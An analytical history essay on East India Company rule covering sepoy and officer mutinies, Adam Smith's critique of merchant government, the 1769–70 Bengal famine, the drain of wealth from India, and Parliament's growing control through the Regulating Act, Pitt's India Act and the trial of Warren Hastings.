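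In 1809 the Company's British officers in Madras mutinied. They resented the better allowances paid to officers in Bengal, and the governor, Sir George Barlow, was cutting some of theirs. Business Standard's *The little-known mutiny by British officers in Madras* reports that 90 per cent of about 1,300 officers refused to obey orders and only about 150 signed a test of loyalty. Officers broke into treasuries to pay their men, seized forts and fought a battle against royal dragoons and cavalry from Mysore. Barlow bypassed the officers and appealed directly to the sepoys. The mutiny was over by mid-September, but the government in Britain later recalled Barlow. *The Company's Sword* finds that the officers escaped punishment.

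They owed this partly to Vellore. Although they had just led their own sepoys into a mutiny, the officers claimed that only they could control the sepoys, and that a governor who encouraged sepoys to disobey their officers was putting the whole empire at risk. John Malcolm, an officer and diplomat, made this case at length. Welsch shows that military men went on using it for decades to overrule civilians.

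In 1824 the Company was at war with Burma, and the 47th Bengal Native Infantry was waiting at Barrackpore, near Calcutta, to march to the front. The army usually helped sepoys move their baggage when animals were scarce, but this time it did not. It was also deducting money from their pay for new knapsacks it had not supplied. A European regiment had just passed through with plenty of animals to carry its belongings. The 47th gave its commander a list of grievances, and some men from two other regiments joined in.

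The commander-in-chief, Sir Edward Paget, came from Calcutta with European infantry and artillery. He ordered the sepoys to give up their arms before he would hear any petition. When they hesitated, he had his troops open fire without a warning shot. Most accounts agree that more than 300 people died, and a doctor found women and children among the wounded. A court martial sentenced another 40 sepoys to death that day. The army hanged six of them and gave the others 14 years' hard labour.

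Peers interprets Barrackpore as a labour dispute in which the Company had changed the terms of a contract and the men refused to work until it put them right. This reading fits the evidence better than Paget's fear of a general revolt, since the sepoys had presented a petition and waited for a reply. It also fits what happened in the 1840s, when several regiments refused to serve in the newly conquered province of Sind without extra pay. The Company disbanded one regiment and punished men in another, then granted an allowance of two rupees a month. Hardinge remarked in 1844 that Indian troops saw collective refusal as a legitimate way to get what they were owed.

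### Whether the Company ruled by consent

John Malcolm wrote in 1830 that "this Army is our safety and our danger". Many British officials shared his worry and talked about an "empire of opinion", meaning that Indians obeyed because they believed the British could not be beaten. If that was right, a few hundred thousand soldiers could have ended Company rule if they had stopped believing it.

Some of the Company's Indian soldiers, or sepoys, deserted during the Burma war. The 60th Bengal Native Infantry lost more than 5 per cent of its men a year to desertion, and one regiment marching to the eastern frontier lost twenty or thirty a night. Fewer men enlisted, and the Bengal army had to send out recruiters for the first time, because until then sepoys had brought in their relatives and neighbours. The Company could punish the deserters it caught, but it could not force the villages of Awadh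 to supply more recruits.

There is also good evidence that pay and discipline kept this risk small. After the war the 60th's desertion rate fell to 0.5 per cent. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the men in all three armies had served for ten to seventeen years, although recruits at first signed on for only three. Up to the 1840s, every sepoy refusal was confined to a few regiments, and the rest of the army carried on as usual.

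Most sepoys consented to serve because the Company paid them, so pay was not an alternative to consent. Discipline could more plausibly replace consent, but it needed people to enforce it. Clive could stand up to his officers in 1766 because the sepoys obeyed him, and Paget could fire on the 47th because he had European troops who would do it. The Company was fairly safe as long as its British officers, European soldiers and Indian regiments did not all refuse together, so it made sense to keep them apart.

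The Company needed a small minority of Indian men to keep thinking that its service was worth having, but it did not need the consent of Indians in general. In a short essay, *The Company That Lived-and Died-by the Sword* (2022), Welsch warns that it is anachronistic to see the sepoys' service as a betrayal, because that assumes they had modern national loyalties. Many Bengal sepoys were not even the Company's subjects until it annexed the rest of Awadh in 1856.

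The Company could buy its soldiers' consent cheaply, but it could also lose it easily. The Bengal army recruited from the same districts, castes and families for decades, and Peers argues that this made its men more loyal to one another than to their officers. A grievance about pay or status could spread through such an army much faster than through the mixed regiments of Madras. The 1857 mutiny, which most of the Bengal army joined, began with whole regiments refusing to load their weapons at drill. *A madness ate into all the Army* (Pinch, 2025) compares these refusals to Gandhi's non-cooperation. The Company's European soldiers could bargain in the same way, and thousands of them protested in 1859 because the Crown had taken over their contracts without asking them.

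## Whether a trading company governed worse than a state would have

The Company had to offer its soldiers terms they would accept, but it could tax the people of Bengal without their consent. Adam Smith argued in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* that a government of merchants was bound to treat such people badly. The book appeared in 1776, three years after Parliament first reorganised the Company's government.

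### Smith's argument

The Company was both ruler and merchant in Bengal, and Adam Smith argued that these roles gave it conflicting interests. Most of Bengal's taxes came from land. Smith reasoned that they would rise with the value of the harvest, and that the harvest would be worth more if more people could buy it. A ruler therefore had good reason to abolish monopolies and let goods move freely. But a merchant buying cloth there to sell in London wanted the weavers to have no other buyers, so that he could pay them less. Smith expected the Company to choose the merchant's profit out of habit, even though the ruler's revenue was larger and would last.

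Adam Smith expected the company's employees in India to govern even worse than its directors. The country belonged to the directors, so they stood to gain from governing it well, if only they could see it. Their employees wanted to make a fortune and go home, after which they would not care if "the whole country was swallowed up by an earthquake". Smith argued that a ban on private trade would push them to trade in secret and use the courts to ruin their competitors. He blamed their situation rather than their characters, and thought that their loudest critics "would probably not have acted better themselves".

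Much of Adam Smith's evidence was hearsay. He had heard of Company officials with opium to sell who made peasants plough up poppies and sow rice so that the opium would fetch a higher price. He also compared company and state rule in the spice islands. The Dutch company was said to have cut the population of several islands to little more than the number needed to feed its garrisons. Under the Portuguese, who traded without an exclusive company, the same islands were said to have been "tolerably well inhabited".

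The evidence from Bengal is firmer. Bhambra (2025), in *Empires, Famine, and the Significance of the Political Economy of Colonialism*, describes how the Company used its new power after 1765 to stop weavers from selling on the open market. They had to accept the Company's low prices, and many became poorer. As Smith had predicted, a merchant used a government to get rid of other buyers.

Scholars disagree about what Smith wanted to do with the Company. Donoghue (2024), in *Adam Smith on the "Wretched Spirit of Monopoly"*, argues that Smith wanted to end the monopoly but keep the Company as an administrator answerable to Parliament. Others think he wanted the Crown to replace it. If Donoghue is right, Smith objected to the combination of trade and government, and the Company's rule should have improved once it stopped trading.

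The Company's defenders, among them its employee John Stuart Mill, later argued that officials who spent their careers on India would govern it better than ministers who came and went with British politics. Smith had conceded part of this, since he thought the councils of Madras and Calcutta had sometimes shown a wisdom worthy of the Roman senate, although their members had trained for trade. Parliament was not a disinterested alternative either, since 13 of the Company's 24 directors sat in it between 1768 and 1774. But the defence depends on a body of professional administrators, which the Company lacked in the 1760s.

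### From the nawab's officials to Cornwallis

After 1765 the Company left most of the government of Bengal to the nawab's officials. It controlled the money and the army, but had little idea what the land produced or what happened to people who could not pay their taxes. In 1769 it sent British supervisors into the districts to find out. In 1772 it abolished the post of deputy diwan, in which Muhammad Reza Khan had managed tax collection, and took over the work itself.

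Warren Hastings became governor of Bengal that year. He put a British collector in each district and set up a civil court and a criminal court there. The collector presided over the civil court, and Muslim law officers tried criminal cases. Appeals from both went to higher courts. Hindus and Muslims kept their own laws on matters such as marriage and inheritance.

The obvious weakness was that the man who collected the taxes also judged disputes about them. Devi Singh's career shows how hard it could be to get a fair hearing. According to Sidhu's *Ryots & Company Rule*, Singh held a contract to collect taxes in Purnea, where cultivators complained in 1772 that he had burned people with hot irons to make them pay. They also accused him of seizing rice, or buying it below the market price, during the famine of 1769–70 and selling it at a huge profit. The British collector called the famine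 charge a "barefaced and notorious Falsehood". The Committee of Circuit, which the Company had just created to sort out the revenue, acquitted Singh.

In 1781 Devi Singh obtained a similar contract for Rangpur, where cultivators rebelled against his agents two years later. Two members of the government tried to prosecute him, but the Company eventually returned his lands and money. The acquittals do not show whether he was guilty, because the officials who judged him belonged to a government that needed the money he collected.

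Some of the Company's own men had reached conclusions much like Smith's. In 1776 the Calcutta councillor Philip Francis asked whether the Company should look "only to temporary profits" or aim at permanence. He wanted it to buy its goods in the market with no advantage over other buyers. Roy takes such statements as evidence that the Company had separated its business from its government by then. But they may show only that Francis wanted this separation, since he had little reason to insist on a rule that everyone was already following.

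Lord Cornwallis went much further. In 1793 he took the civil courts away from the collectors and gave them to separate judges, who could hear complaints against the collectors. Much higher salaries replaced private trade for officials in revenue and justice, and only employees in the commercial branch could still trade for themselves. Bhambra quotes the historian Robert Travers, who sees in the new courts "at least the semblance of an independent judiciary".

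Bengal's tax revenue let the Company pay its officials enough to make honesty worthwhile. Smith had thought a ban on private trade hopeless because the Company's trading profits could not pay for better salaries, but he had overlooked taxes. Nogues-Marco reports that the head of the government in India came to earn more than 3,500 times the average income of an Indian labourer. Cornwallis also closed the senior posts to Indians, so the new administration was more honest than the old one but made less use of the people who knew the country best.

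### Mughal titles, missionaries and colleges

The Company also needed people to accept its right to govern. Roy argues that it had to pose as the heir to an old Indian tradition, because taxpayers would be less willing to pay a foreign conqueror. It called itself the emperor's diwan, kept Persian as the language of government until the 1830s, and minted rupees in the name of Shah Alam until 1835, nearly thirty years after he died. Hastings paid scholars to compile a code of Hindu law for the courts. At least one British officer, Alexander Dow, admitted that the Company held Bengal by force and only "in appearance" by the emperor's grant.

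Some of this tradition was also convenient for the Company. Bhambra argues that Company officials wrongly believed the Mughal emperor had owned all the land. As his successor, the Company could then call its tax a rent. A landlord could claim whatever the land yielded beyond the costs of farming it, while custom had set some limits on what a ruler could tax.

For most of its rule the Company did not try to change what its subjects believed. It feared that Christian preaching would provoke the people who paid its taxes and served in its army, so it barred unlicensed missionaries. The Baptist William Carey had to work from Serampore, a Danish settlement near Calcutta. Evangelicals in Britain campaigned against the policy, and in 1813 Parliament opened India to missionaries, who could appeal to the Board of Control if the Company refused them a licence.

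The Company had more influence over the beliefs of its own officials. In 1800 Lord Wellesley founded a college at Fort William in Calcutta to teach new recruits Indian languages. The directors preferred to train recruits in England and opened a college there, which later moved to Haileybury. The economist Thomas Malthus taught at the directors' college until 1834. He had argued that famine is nature's last check on a population that has outgrown its food. According to Nogues-Marco, this doctrine encouraged officials to withhold famine relief, on the grounds that it would only produce more poor people. Roy accepts that the doctrine influenced some officials.

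The colleges therefore only partly support the case for professional administrators. They taught officials languages and gave them a common training, but they also taught a theory that officials could use to excuse doing nothing. Bhambra cites the historian Eric Stokes, who thought that British economists could test their ideas about government in India as they never could at home. British landlords could use their seats in Parliament to defeat a tax on rent, while Indian cultivators had no seats there.

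### The Bengal famine of 1769–70

The Mughal tradition that the Company claimed to inherit imposed duties on rulers. Abu'l Fazl, the emperor Akbar's chronicler, described taxes as the wages a king earned by protecting his people. In a famine, people expected the ruler to reduce taxes, hand out grain and stop merchants from exporting it. The Company faced a famine within five years of becoming diwan.

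According to Roy's *Were Indian Famines 'Natural' Or 'Manmade'?* (2016), rainfall in Bengal had been erratic for two years, and a smallpox epidemic added to the deaths. Historians usually say that a third of the population died, but nobody had counted the population, so totals based on that fraction differ. Nogues-Marco and Bhambra give 10 million deaths, while Roy's population figures would imply 14 million. Other estimates are as low as about 1 million.

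In November 1772 Hastings reported to the directors on the revenue. Collections had fallen by roughly a seventh in the famine year, but in 1771 they were higher than in 1768, even though he believed that at least a third of the people had died and much of the land lay uncultivated. He wrote that revenue should have fallen with everything else, but had not because it was "violently kept up to its former standard". One method was a levy that made surviving villagers pay the taxes of neighbours who had died or fled.

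This is very damaging evidence against the Company, but it does not quite fit Smith's theory. Smith expected the Company to do harm as a merchant and thought a ruler would want the people to prosper, yet this harm came from taxation, which was part of the Company's role as ruler. A government that planned to tax Bengal for the next century should have let cultivators keep enough to survive and plant again. The Company was short of money and had to pay soldiers and buy goods for London. Its trade increased its need for quick revenue, but a state at war could have needed money just as urgently.

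The merchants may have made things worse too. Smith thought the Company's employees had "perhaps" helped turn a shortage into a famine by restricting the rice trade. The cultivators of Purnea made a similar charge against Devi Singh. The Company tried to stop hoarding and exports, but it relied on employees and contractors who could profit from high prices.

Roy thinks it naive to suppose that such a weak government could have caused or relieved the famine. He calculates that if the Company had spent its whole revenue of 15 million rupees on rice at the famine price, it could have extended the lives of those who died by ten days, in a famine that lasted more than 300 days. He also thinks tax relief would not have helped much, because the rich would have received the largest share.

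The calculation depends heavily on the death toll. Roy divides the rice among 14 million people, which gives each about 5 kilograms. If only a million were in mortal danger, the same rice would have lasted them about 140 days. More people would have needed food than died, so relief on that scale would still have been very hard. But in his argument about tax relief, Roy overlooks the levy on survivors, which the Company could have stopped collecting without buying any rice. The levy took money from the villages that had lost the most people.

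Comparing the Company with earlier rulers gives mixed evidence on whether it governed worse. Bhambra cites the historian Irfan Habib's finding that Bengal had no serious famine on record under the Mughals. She also describes how the Company removed tax collectors who would not press people in hard times and appointed men with no ties to the area. *Colonial India and the Bengal Famine*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, likewise argues that the Company's tax system damaged the economy during the famine of 1769–70 and disrupted relief. But at least 4 million people died in western India in 1630–32, even though the Mughal emperor Shah Jahan distributed food and cancelled taxes. The Company probably did not cause the shortage of 1769–70, but it made survival harder by taxing as if the shortage had not happened.

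### How much wealth left India

Indian nationalists later made a broader charge, that British rule had moved wealth out of the country every year without return. Karl Marx made a similar argument in newspaper articles in 1853, and complained that the Company had neglected the irrigation on which Indian farming depended. From 1867 Dadabhai Naoroji, a cotton trader and politician from Bombay, produced the first estimates of this "drain". His followers counted heavy land taxes, spending on an army and officials who served British purposes, and exports for which India received nothing.

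Nogues-Marco tries to measure all three from the Company's own accounts. Exports are the hardest to measure, because the accounts mixed the debts of the trading firm with those of the government. She starts from an estimate that by 1815 India had sent Britain about £30 million more in goods than it had received in goods and silver. She treats this as the firm's debt to India, and the rest of the Company's debt as the government's. She then uses each year's budget surplus or deficit to update the government's share, and counts the rest of the total as the firm's debt, which Indian taxpayers ended up owing. That debt came to more than 10 per cent of India's national income in 1833 and 13 per cent in 1858.

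These percentages compare a debt that built up over decades with a single year's income, so the annual loss through this channel was probably well under 1 per cent of income. But the income figure covers all of India, and the Company ruled only part of it for much of the period. The percentages also leave out pensions and other payments in England, which Nogues-Marco counts as government spending.

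Roy's figure for early Bengal is much smaller because he counts only the profit on goods sent to London as money leaving the country. He puts the revenue at 8 per cent of Bengal's income in 1763. At most a third of that revenue was spent on those goods. The nationalists would count the goods themselves, and they seem to be right. Although the weavers were paid, the money came from taxes on other people in Bengal, and the cloth went abroad. If the goods are counted, Bengal was then losing up to 2.7 per cent of its income a year by Roy's figures.

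Whether that was a lot depends on what would otherwise have happened to the money. Habib, whom Nogues-Marco cites, thinks Britain's total investment around 1801 was probably no more than 7 per cent of its income, so 2.7 per cent could have paid for a good deal of irrigation. A nawab might instead have spent it on a war, though his soldiers would have spent their pay in Bengal.

Other economic historians doubt that the drain explains much of India's poverty. In 1963 Morris D. Morris argued that India was poor because its farms and workshops produced little, and that British rule probably helped by bringing order and better transport. The figures on income, trade, prices and population in *The Cambridge Economic History of India*, which Dharma Kumar edited in 1983, seemed to support him. Habib objected that Kumar had studied a colonial economy while overlooking colonialism. Low productivity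 can explain why India was poor in 1800, but it doesn't show whether a government that spent more at home would have made the country less poor.

Nogues-Marco's wage figures also include a decline that began before the Company ruled Bengal. An unskilled worker spent about 47 per cent of his wages on enough grain to live on in 1595, and nearly all of them in the early nineteenth century. But 1595 was a high point, and average incomes had been falling for much of the two centuries before the Company took Bengal, though they came close to bare subsistence only under its rule.

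### After the trade ended

If Smith was right to object mainly to merchants ruling, the Company's government should have improved after Parliament ended its trade in 1833. The accounts show little sign of improvement. Spending on buildings, roads and other public works was already falling before the Company lost its trade and kept falling afterwards, from about £773,000 in 1827–28 to £157,000 in 1832–33 and £57,000 in 1837–38. A famine in northern India in 1837–38 killed around 800,000 people. By Nogues-Marco's measure, unpaid exports also kept growing, because the Company continued to finance private merchants and charge the debts to India.

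The Company did build more later. It restored two canals on the Jumna in the 1830s, finished large irrigation works on the Ganges and the Godavari in the 1840s and 1850s, and spent £2.7 million on public works in 1857–58. It approved irrigation only if it expected the new crops to bring in enough extra land tax, much as Smith thought a ruler would. This may help explain why these canals were all in regions where the land tax could still rise. The Permanent Settlement had ruled out increases in Bengal. Geography also mattered. Bengal was wetter, and Roy points out that engineers of the time preferred rivers fed by melting snow, which flowed all year.

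The strongest evidence that the trading company was not the whole problem is the record after the Crown took over in 1858. Local officials made the Orissa famine of 1865–67 worse by repeatedly refusing to import food. Famines in 1876–78, 1896–97 and 1899–1900 each killed more than a million people and, according to Roy, together wiped out almost all of India's natural population growth in the last quarter of the century. Bhambra counts twelve famines in ninety years of Company rule and finds that famines became more frequent and more deadly between 1860 and 1900. Some of the increase may come from better records, which Roy dates only from the middle of the century, and the drought of 1876 was exceptionally severe. Even so, it is hard to argue that the Crown protected people from famine better than the Company had.

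Roy does not think colonial rule can explain these famines. In Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023), he writes that intense droughts were common in the region but, unusually, stopped causing mass deaths after 1900. British rule lasted until 1947, so in his view it cannot explain both the famines and their disappearance. He gives more weight to what the state learned about weather, crops and relief, and to the railways, which made it cheaper to move grain.

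This test is too strict, because a colonial government could change its policies and remain colonial. From the 1870s, official inquiries rejected Malthus's view of famine and called for organised relief and irrigation. If those changes saved lives after 1900, more people probably died under earlier governments because they had not made them. As Roy says, some of those governments lacked the knowledge, but the officials who kept pressing villages for taxes during the famine of 1769–70 could tell, even without better statistics, that people were starving.

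The economist Amartya Sen instead argues that famines do not occur in working democracies, because a government that lets people starve will face a hostile press and lose elections. His explanation applies to both the Company and the Crown. Bhambra replies that the Mughals often managed famines without democracy, and that Britain had a parliament throughout. But Indians could not vote for that parliament, so its existence does not test Sen's claim. In 1943–44, after 85 years of Crown rule, more than two million people died in another Bengal famine, according to History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*.

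## How far Parliament controlled the Company from 1767 to 1853

Indians could not vote for the British Parliament, but from 1767 Parliament was the body best able to change how the Company governed them. At first, Parliament mainly wanted a share of the Company's money.

### The £400,000 a year

When news of the diwani reached London, the Company's shareholders demanded a larger dividend. They raised it from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and to 12.5 per cent in 1767, although the Company was in debt and the directors objected. The Company's employees were coming home with fortunes, and people had begun to ask what right a trading company had to rule a province. In November 1766 the House of Commons decided to hold an inquiry. Five acts followed in 1767, which Ilbert's *Government of India* describes.

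Two of the acts let the Company keep its territory and revenue in Bengal for two years in return for paying the government £400,000 a year. Ilbert thinks this was the first time Parliament directly recognised the Company's conquests. Another act overruled the shareholders and held the dividend at 10 per cent. The Company gave up money but avoided a ruling on who owned Bengal. Burke supported the Company in those years and, according to Srivastava, worried that ministers were trying to infringe the privileges in its charter.

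A new agreement in 1769 extended the Company's payments to the government for five years and let the Company raise its dividend back to 12.5 per cent, by no more than one percentage point a year. If the dividend fell below 10 per cent, the government's payment would fall too. Ministers therefore had a financial reason to want high dividends from a company that could not afford them. The directors kept declaring dividends of 12 and 12.5 per cent until the money ran out.

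Parliament assumed that the Company was making enormous profits. From 1767 it demanded to see the Company's ledgers every year, but they were too unreliable to show that this was wrong.

### The loan of 1773

The Company tried to reform itself before Parliament reformed it. In 1769 it sent three supervisors to India, including the former governor Henry Vansittart, but their ship disappeared on the voyage. In the spring of 1772 it proposed a bill of its own, but the Commons rejected it and appointed a select committee to investigate the Company. The committee reported that Indian princes and others in Bengal had given out £5,940,987 between 1757 and 1766, not counting the grant to Clive after Plassey.

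By July 1772 debts and unsold goods had left the Company £1,293,000 short of what it needed for the next three months, as its directors admitted. In August they told Lord North that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save the Company. They also planned to send out another group of supervisors, but Parliament forbade this in December, officially because the Company could not afford the expense.

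Accounts differ about the size of the loan that Parliament granted in 1773. Srivastava puts it at £1.5 million, while Ilbert, citing the statute, gives £1.4 million at 4 per cent interest. The bill's title in the House of Lords journal mentions only "a Sum of Money" that the government would raise by issuing Exchequer bills (short-term public debt). Ilbert's figure is probably right because he sets out the terms of the act in detail. The higher figure may have been rounded, or confused with the £1.5 million to which the Company had to reduce its bond debt.

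The loan came with strict conditions. The Company could not pay a dividend above 6 per cent until it had repaid the money, or above 7 per cent until it had reduced its bond debt. It had to show its accounts to the Treasury every six months. It could accept no more than £300,000 a year in bills from its employees in India, who had sent £1 million of them without warning in 1771. In return, the government suspended the Company's annual payment of £400,000 until it had repaid the loan.

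The directors protested, but they had no other lender. Parliament passed the loan and the accompanying Regulating Act by enormous majorities. The loan gave ministers a quick way to discipline the Company, but the limits on the dividend would lapse once the Company had reduced its debts.

### The Regulating Act

Parliament declared in the preamble to the *Regulating Act* that the Company's charters lacked "sufficient force and efficacy" to prevent abuses in its government. The *Regulating Act* created a governor-general and four councillors to run Bengal and supervise the other presidencies. The five would decide by majority vote, and the governor-general would break ties. Parliament gave the governor-general £25,000 a year and each councillor £10,000 from the Company's revenues, and banned them from trading privately or taking presents.

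Parliament named all five members of this council in the act, for five years, and only the king could remove them early, if the directors asked him to. Warren Hastings, the governor-general, and Richard Barwell were Company employees. General John Clavering, Colonel George Monson and Philip Francis came out from Britain and usually voted together against Hastings. The Company's men were therefore in the minority until Monson died in 1776, when Hastings could win with his casting vote. Srivastava writes that the Company held a majority on the council, but Ilbert's account of the statute does not support that for the first few years. The description fits the later council better, since the right to make appointments was due to return to the Company after five years.

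Parliament had put its own nominees in control of Bengal, and their majority could stop the governor-general, Warren Hastings, from acting. But they could not govern well without him, and the two sides spent two years obstructing each other. The quarrel continued long after the nominees lost their majority, and in 1780 Hastings wounded one of them, Philip Francis, in a duel.

Parliament also tried to control who could start wars. Madras and Bombay now needed the Bengal government's consent before going to war or making a treaty with an Indian ruler, except in emergencies or under special orders from the Company in London. In March 1775 the Bombay government made a treaty with a claimant to the leadership of the Marathas and went to war on his behalf without asking the Bengal government. The Bengal government condemned the treaty, but the Company's directors later approved of it. The war lasted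 until 1782.

A new supreme court in Calcutta, with judges appointed by the Crown, could try British subjects for crimes and "oppressions". It could not try the governor-general or his councillors, who had the most power to oppress people, except for treason or felony.

Perhaps the most useful clause required the directors to send ministers copies of parts of the governor-general's reports within fourteen days of receiving them. Anything about revenue went to the Treasury, and anything about civil or military affairs went to a secretary of state. Ministers could now read about what was happening in India, though they had no general power to change the directors' replies.

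### The failed recall and Fox's bill

It became clear in 1782 that, under these arrangements, Parliament could demand a dismissal but could not make the Company carry it out. The House of Commons called on the directors to remove Hastings, and they agreed in August. In October, under pressure from the shareholders, the Company reversed the decision, saying it would be wrong to remove a man who was conducting a war with such "exertions, ability, and unanimity". Hastings stayed until 1785.

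The Company still depended on public money. In 1783 Parliament gave it more time to pay what it owed, advanced it more money and let it pay a dividend of 4 per cent at Christmas, according to the British Parliament's *East India Company Debts*. Shortly before Christmas, ministers tried to take over its government altogether.

The bill came from Charles James Fox, a leader of the coalition government with North, and Burke did much of the work on it. It would have replaced the directors and the Court of Proprietors with seven commissioners, whom Parliament would name for four years, and a group of assistants under them to manage the trade. The proposed commissioners all supported the coalition. Opponents objected that Fox's friends could hand out jobs in India to win support in the Commons, even if he lost office.

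The directors petitioned against the bill, which they said would seize their property and continue the trade "at their risk but without their consent or control". The Commons passed it anyway. The House of Lords journal for December 1783 records the directors' petition to the peers, but the bill failed there only because George III also wanted to be rid of Fox. He let it be known that he would regard anyone who voted for the bill as his enemy. The Lords rejected it, and the king dismissed the coalition and made William Pitt the Younger prime minister.

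### Pitt's India Act and the Board of Control

Pitt wanted much of the control that Fox had sought, but he left the Company's institutions in place. His act of 1784 created the Board of Control, a group of up to six privy councillors, including a secretary of state and the chancellor of the exchequer. The Board could "superintend, direct and control" the Company's government and revenues. The directors still ran the trade, but the Board saw their despatches on government and revenue before they went out and could change them.

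The directors also kept the power to fill most of the Company's jobs. Philips (1940), in *The East India Company 1784-1834*, quotes Pitt's aim of giving the Crown control of Indian policy "with as little means of corrupt influence as possible". Pitt insisted on keeping all 24 directors, partly so that no small group would control the patronage. Between 1793 and 1812 the directors appointed about 40 civil servants, 240 army cadets and 30 assistant surgeons in an average year. Richard Atkinson, a director who worked with the minister Henry Dundas, suggested that the government should nominate the Company's chairman every year and run the board through him, but Pitt ignored the suggestion.

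The shareholders lost the most power. They could no longer overturn a directors' decision that the Board had approved, so they could not protect another governor-general as they had protected Hastings.

For urgent or confidential matters, the Board could send orders through a Secret Committee of no more than three directors. Philips finds that this committee wrote many secret despatches itself and protested against others, although many accounts say it had to forward the Board's orders without discussing them. When the Board overruled the committee's members, they sometimes signed "acting ministerially only" and recorded why they disagreed. In 1802 Lord Castlereagh, the Board's president, twice tried to send sealed orders through the committee, and both times it made him reveal their contents.

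The strength of the Board therefore depended partly on its president. Dundas met the Company's chairman and deputy chairman every week. George Tierney, president in 1806 and 1807, left the secret business to the committee. In 1829 Lord Ellenborough became the first president to hold the committee strictly to its limited role in the statute.

In 1787 ministers wanted to send four royal regiments to India at the Company's expense. The directors refused to pay, arguing that the act of 1784 did not oblige them to. Pitt responded with another act in 1788, which declared that the Board had the power to make the Company pay. He had to accept some limits on that power to get the act through the Commons.

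Ministers soon had most of the control they wanted over the Company's senior posts in India. The directors formally chose the governor-general, the governors and the army commanders, but Philips shows that ministers usually nominated them and the directors had in effect a veto. In 1786, after the conflict between Hastings and Francis, Parliament also allowed the governor-general to overrule his council. Lord Cornwallis, the first to hold this power, had been chosen by ministers and owed the directors very little.

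The Company's records were slow to improve. From 1785 Dundas presented an annual "India Budget" to the Commons, but in August that year the directors complained that Bengal's general books had no entries since 1781–82. Mann finds that London could not work out the cost of the wars of 1778 to 1784 until 1787, and even then had only round figures for Madras and Bombay. One difficulty was that many Indian clerks in Bengal kept the books in Bengali, with short summaries in English. The figures remained unreliable for years, but Parliament's right to see the records was still useful. Mann argues that the Company produced consolidated accounts and forecasts only because Parliament insisted on them.

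### The trial of Warren Hastings

Burke wanted Parliament to punish past misconduct. In 1786 he began an inquiry into Hastings's government and repeatedly requested the Company's records. The Commons voted to impeach Hastings, and his trial before the House of Lords opened in February 1788. The trial was so fashionable that tickets sold for as much as £50.

The charges included the seizure of treasure in Awadh, corruption over presents and contracts, and Hastings's treatment of Chait Singh, the raja of Benares, who held his territory under the Company. Hastings had demanded extra money from him for the Company's wars. When the raja delayed, Hastings went to Benares in 1781 and had him arrested. An uprising followed, and the Company replaced Chait Singh.

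Burke had set out the principle of his case in 1783, when he defended Fox's bill. He argued that nobody owns political power over other people, so anyone who has it holds it in trust. A trustee must account for how he uses that power and can lose it if he abuses it. The Company's power came from the Crown and Parliament, so the Company was answerable to them. At the trial Burke went further and argued that Parliament could not have given Hastings arbitrary power even if it had wanted to, because no lawful government has such power. He denied that Asia was any different, saying that the Mughal emperor had never delegated his full power to his officers either.

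Hastings replied that the Company's rights over Benares came from Mughal custom, and called himself their "involuntary instrument". He warned that if a future act of Parliament took those rights away, Benares would be a burden instead of a benefit. His defence was shrewd because the Company had acquired much of its territory by Indian grants and treaties. But Burke objected that it left no court, British or Indian, that could hold Hastings to account for how he used those rights.

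The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795. Burke had expected this and blamed corruption and the Company's connections in Parliament, but there were other reasons. The Lords insisted on the rules of evidence used in criminal courts, so Burke had to prove particular crimes, not just bad government. The trial had lasted seven years, many of the peers who heard the opening had died or stopped coming, and only 29 voted on the verdict. Cornwallis, whom ministers had sent to reform Bengal, had testified in Hastings's favour.

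The Company did not treat Hastings as a disgraced man. The directors had thanked him unanimously in 1785 for his "long, faithful and able services", and after the trial the Company gave him a pension. In 1798 he canvassed by post for Colonel Sweny Toone, a retired Bengal officer who wanted to be a director, and obtained promises of at least 50 votes. Toone won by just over 200 votes.

The trial showed that Parliament could make a governor-general spend years publicly answering for his actions, but it did not establish that he could be convicted for them. Burke's idea of a trust had more success in legislation. In 1833 Parliament declared that the Company held its Indian territories "in trust" for the Crown, as Nogues-Marco notes.

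### How much influence the Company had in Parliament

The Company had friends in Parliament, as Burke said, but the number it could direct is easy to exaggerate. Thirteen of the 24 directors sat there between 1768 and 1774, when the Commons had 558 members. After 1773 six directors retired each year and usually returned the next, so there were only about thirty directors in all, including those temporarily out of office. Any larger count of "Company MPs" has to include shareholders, shipowners and former employees.

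MPs connected with the Company wanted different things. Philips distinguishes three groups: City merchants and shipowners who profited from the monopoly, returned employees, and private traders who wanted to break it. An MP could own the Company's stock for the dividend and still vote for tighter regulation, especially if he thought the directors were ruining his investment. The number of shareholders in the Commons therefore does not show how they would vote.

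Ministers also influenced the Company's elections. Between 1788 and 1800 Dundas used the government's support to decide who became a director, and people said he kept a waiting list. In 1794 he got Charles Grant elected after a two-month canvass, although many candidates canvassed for four or five years. As a courtesy, the directors also gave the Board of Control a share of the appointments in India. Tierney sought ministerial support to become a director in 1788 but failed to get it. He became a troublesome opponent of the government in the Commons, and in 1806 he was head of the Board of Control.

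The Company's record in Parliament suggests that it had real but limited influence there. It could not defeat the acts of 1773 or stop Fox's bill in the Commons, and it later lost both its monopolies. But its allies helped it get good terms. North let it keep its monopoly in 1773, Pitt let the directors keep their patronage in 1784, and in 1833 its shareholders gave up a trading business for a guaranteed income.

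### The charter of 1793 and Wellesley's wars

By 1793 ministers and directors had learned to work together, and Parliament renewed the Company's privileges for twenty years with little argument. The *East India Company Act 1793* allowed some additional private trade and gave the president of the Board of Control a casting vote. The Board's salaries would now come from the Company's revenues, and the shareholders' dividend could rise to 10.5 per cent. The Company was also supposed to pay the Treasury £500,000 a year from any surplus.

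Parliament declared in 1784, and later repeated, that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and the policy of this nation". The 1784 act barred the governor-general from starting a war without orders from London, unless an enemy had attacked the British or their allies or was preparing to. This exception was probably unavoidable because orders took so long to arrive, but the governor-general decided whether it applied.

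Hastings had already shown how an official could get round such a rule. The directors had told him not to interfere in disputes between the "Country Powers", meaning Indian states. In June 1784, two months before Pitt's act became law, he justified interfering at Delhi by arguing that the Mughal emperor was not a country power. He wrote that the term implied permanence, and that the emperor was more like "a splendid bubble".

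Cornwallis went to war with Mysore in 1790 after its ruler, Tipu Sultan, attacked an ally of the Company, and took about half of Tipu's territory. Lord Wellesley, who became governor-general in 1798, used the exception much more aggressively. Tipu had asked the French at Mauritius for troops, and Wellesley treated this as preparation for war. He destroyed Tipu's government in 1799, took half of Awadh in 1801, and fought the Marathas from 1803.

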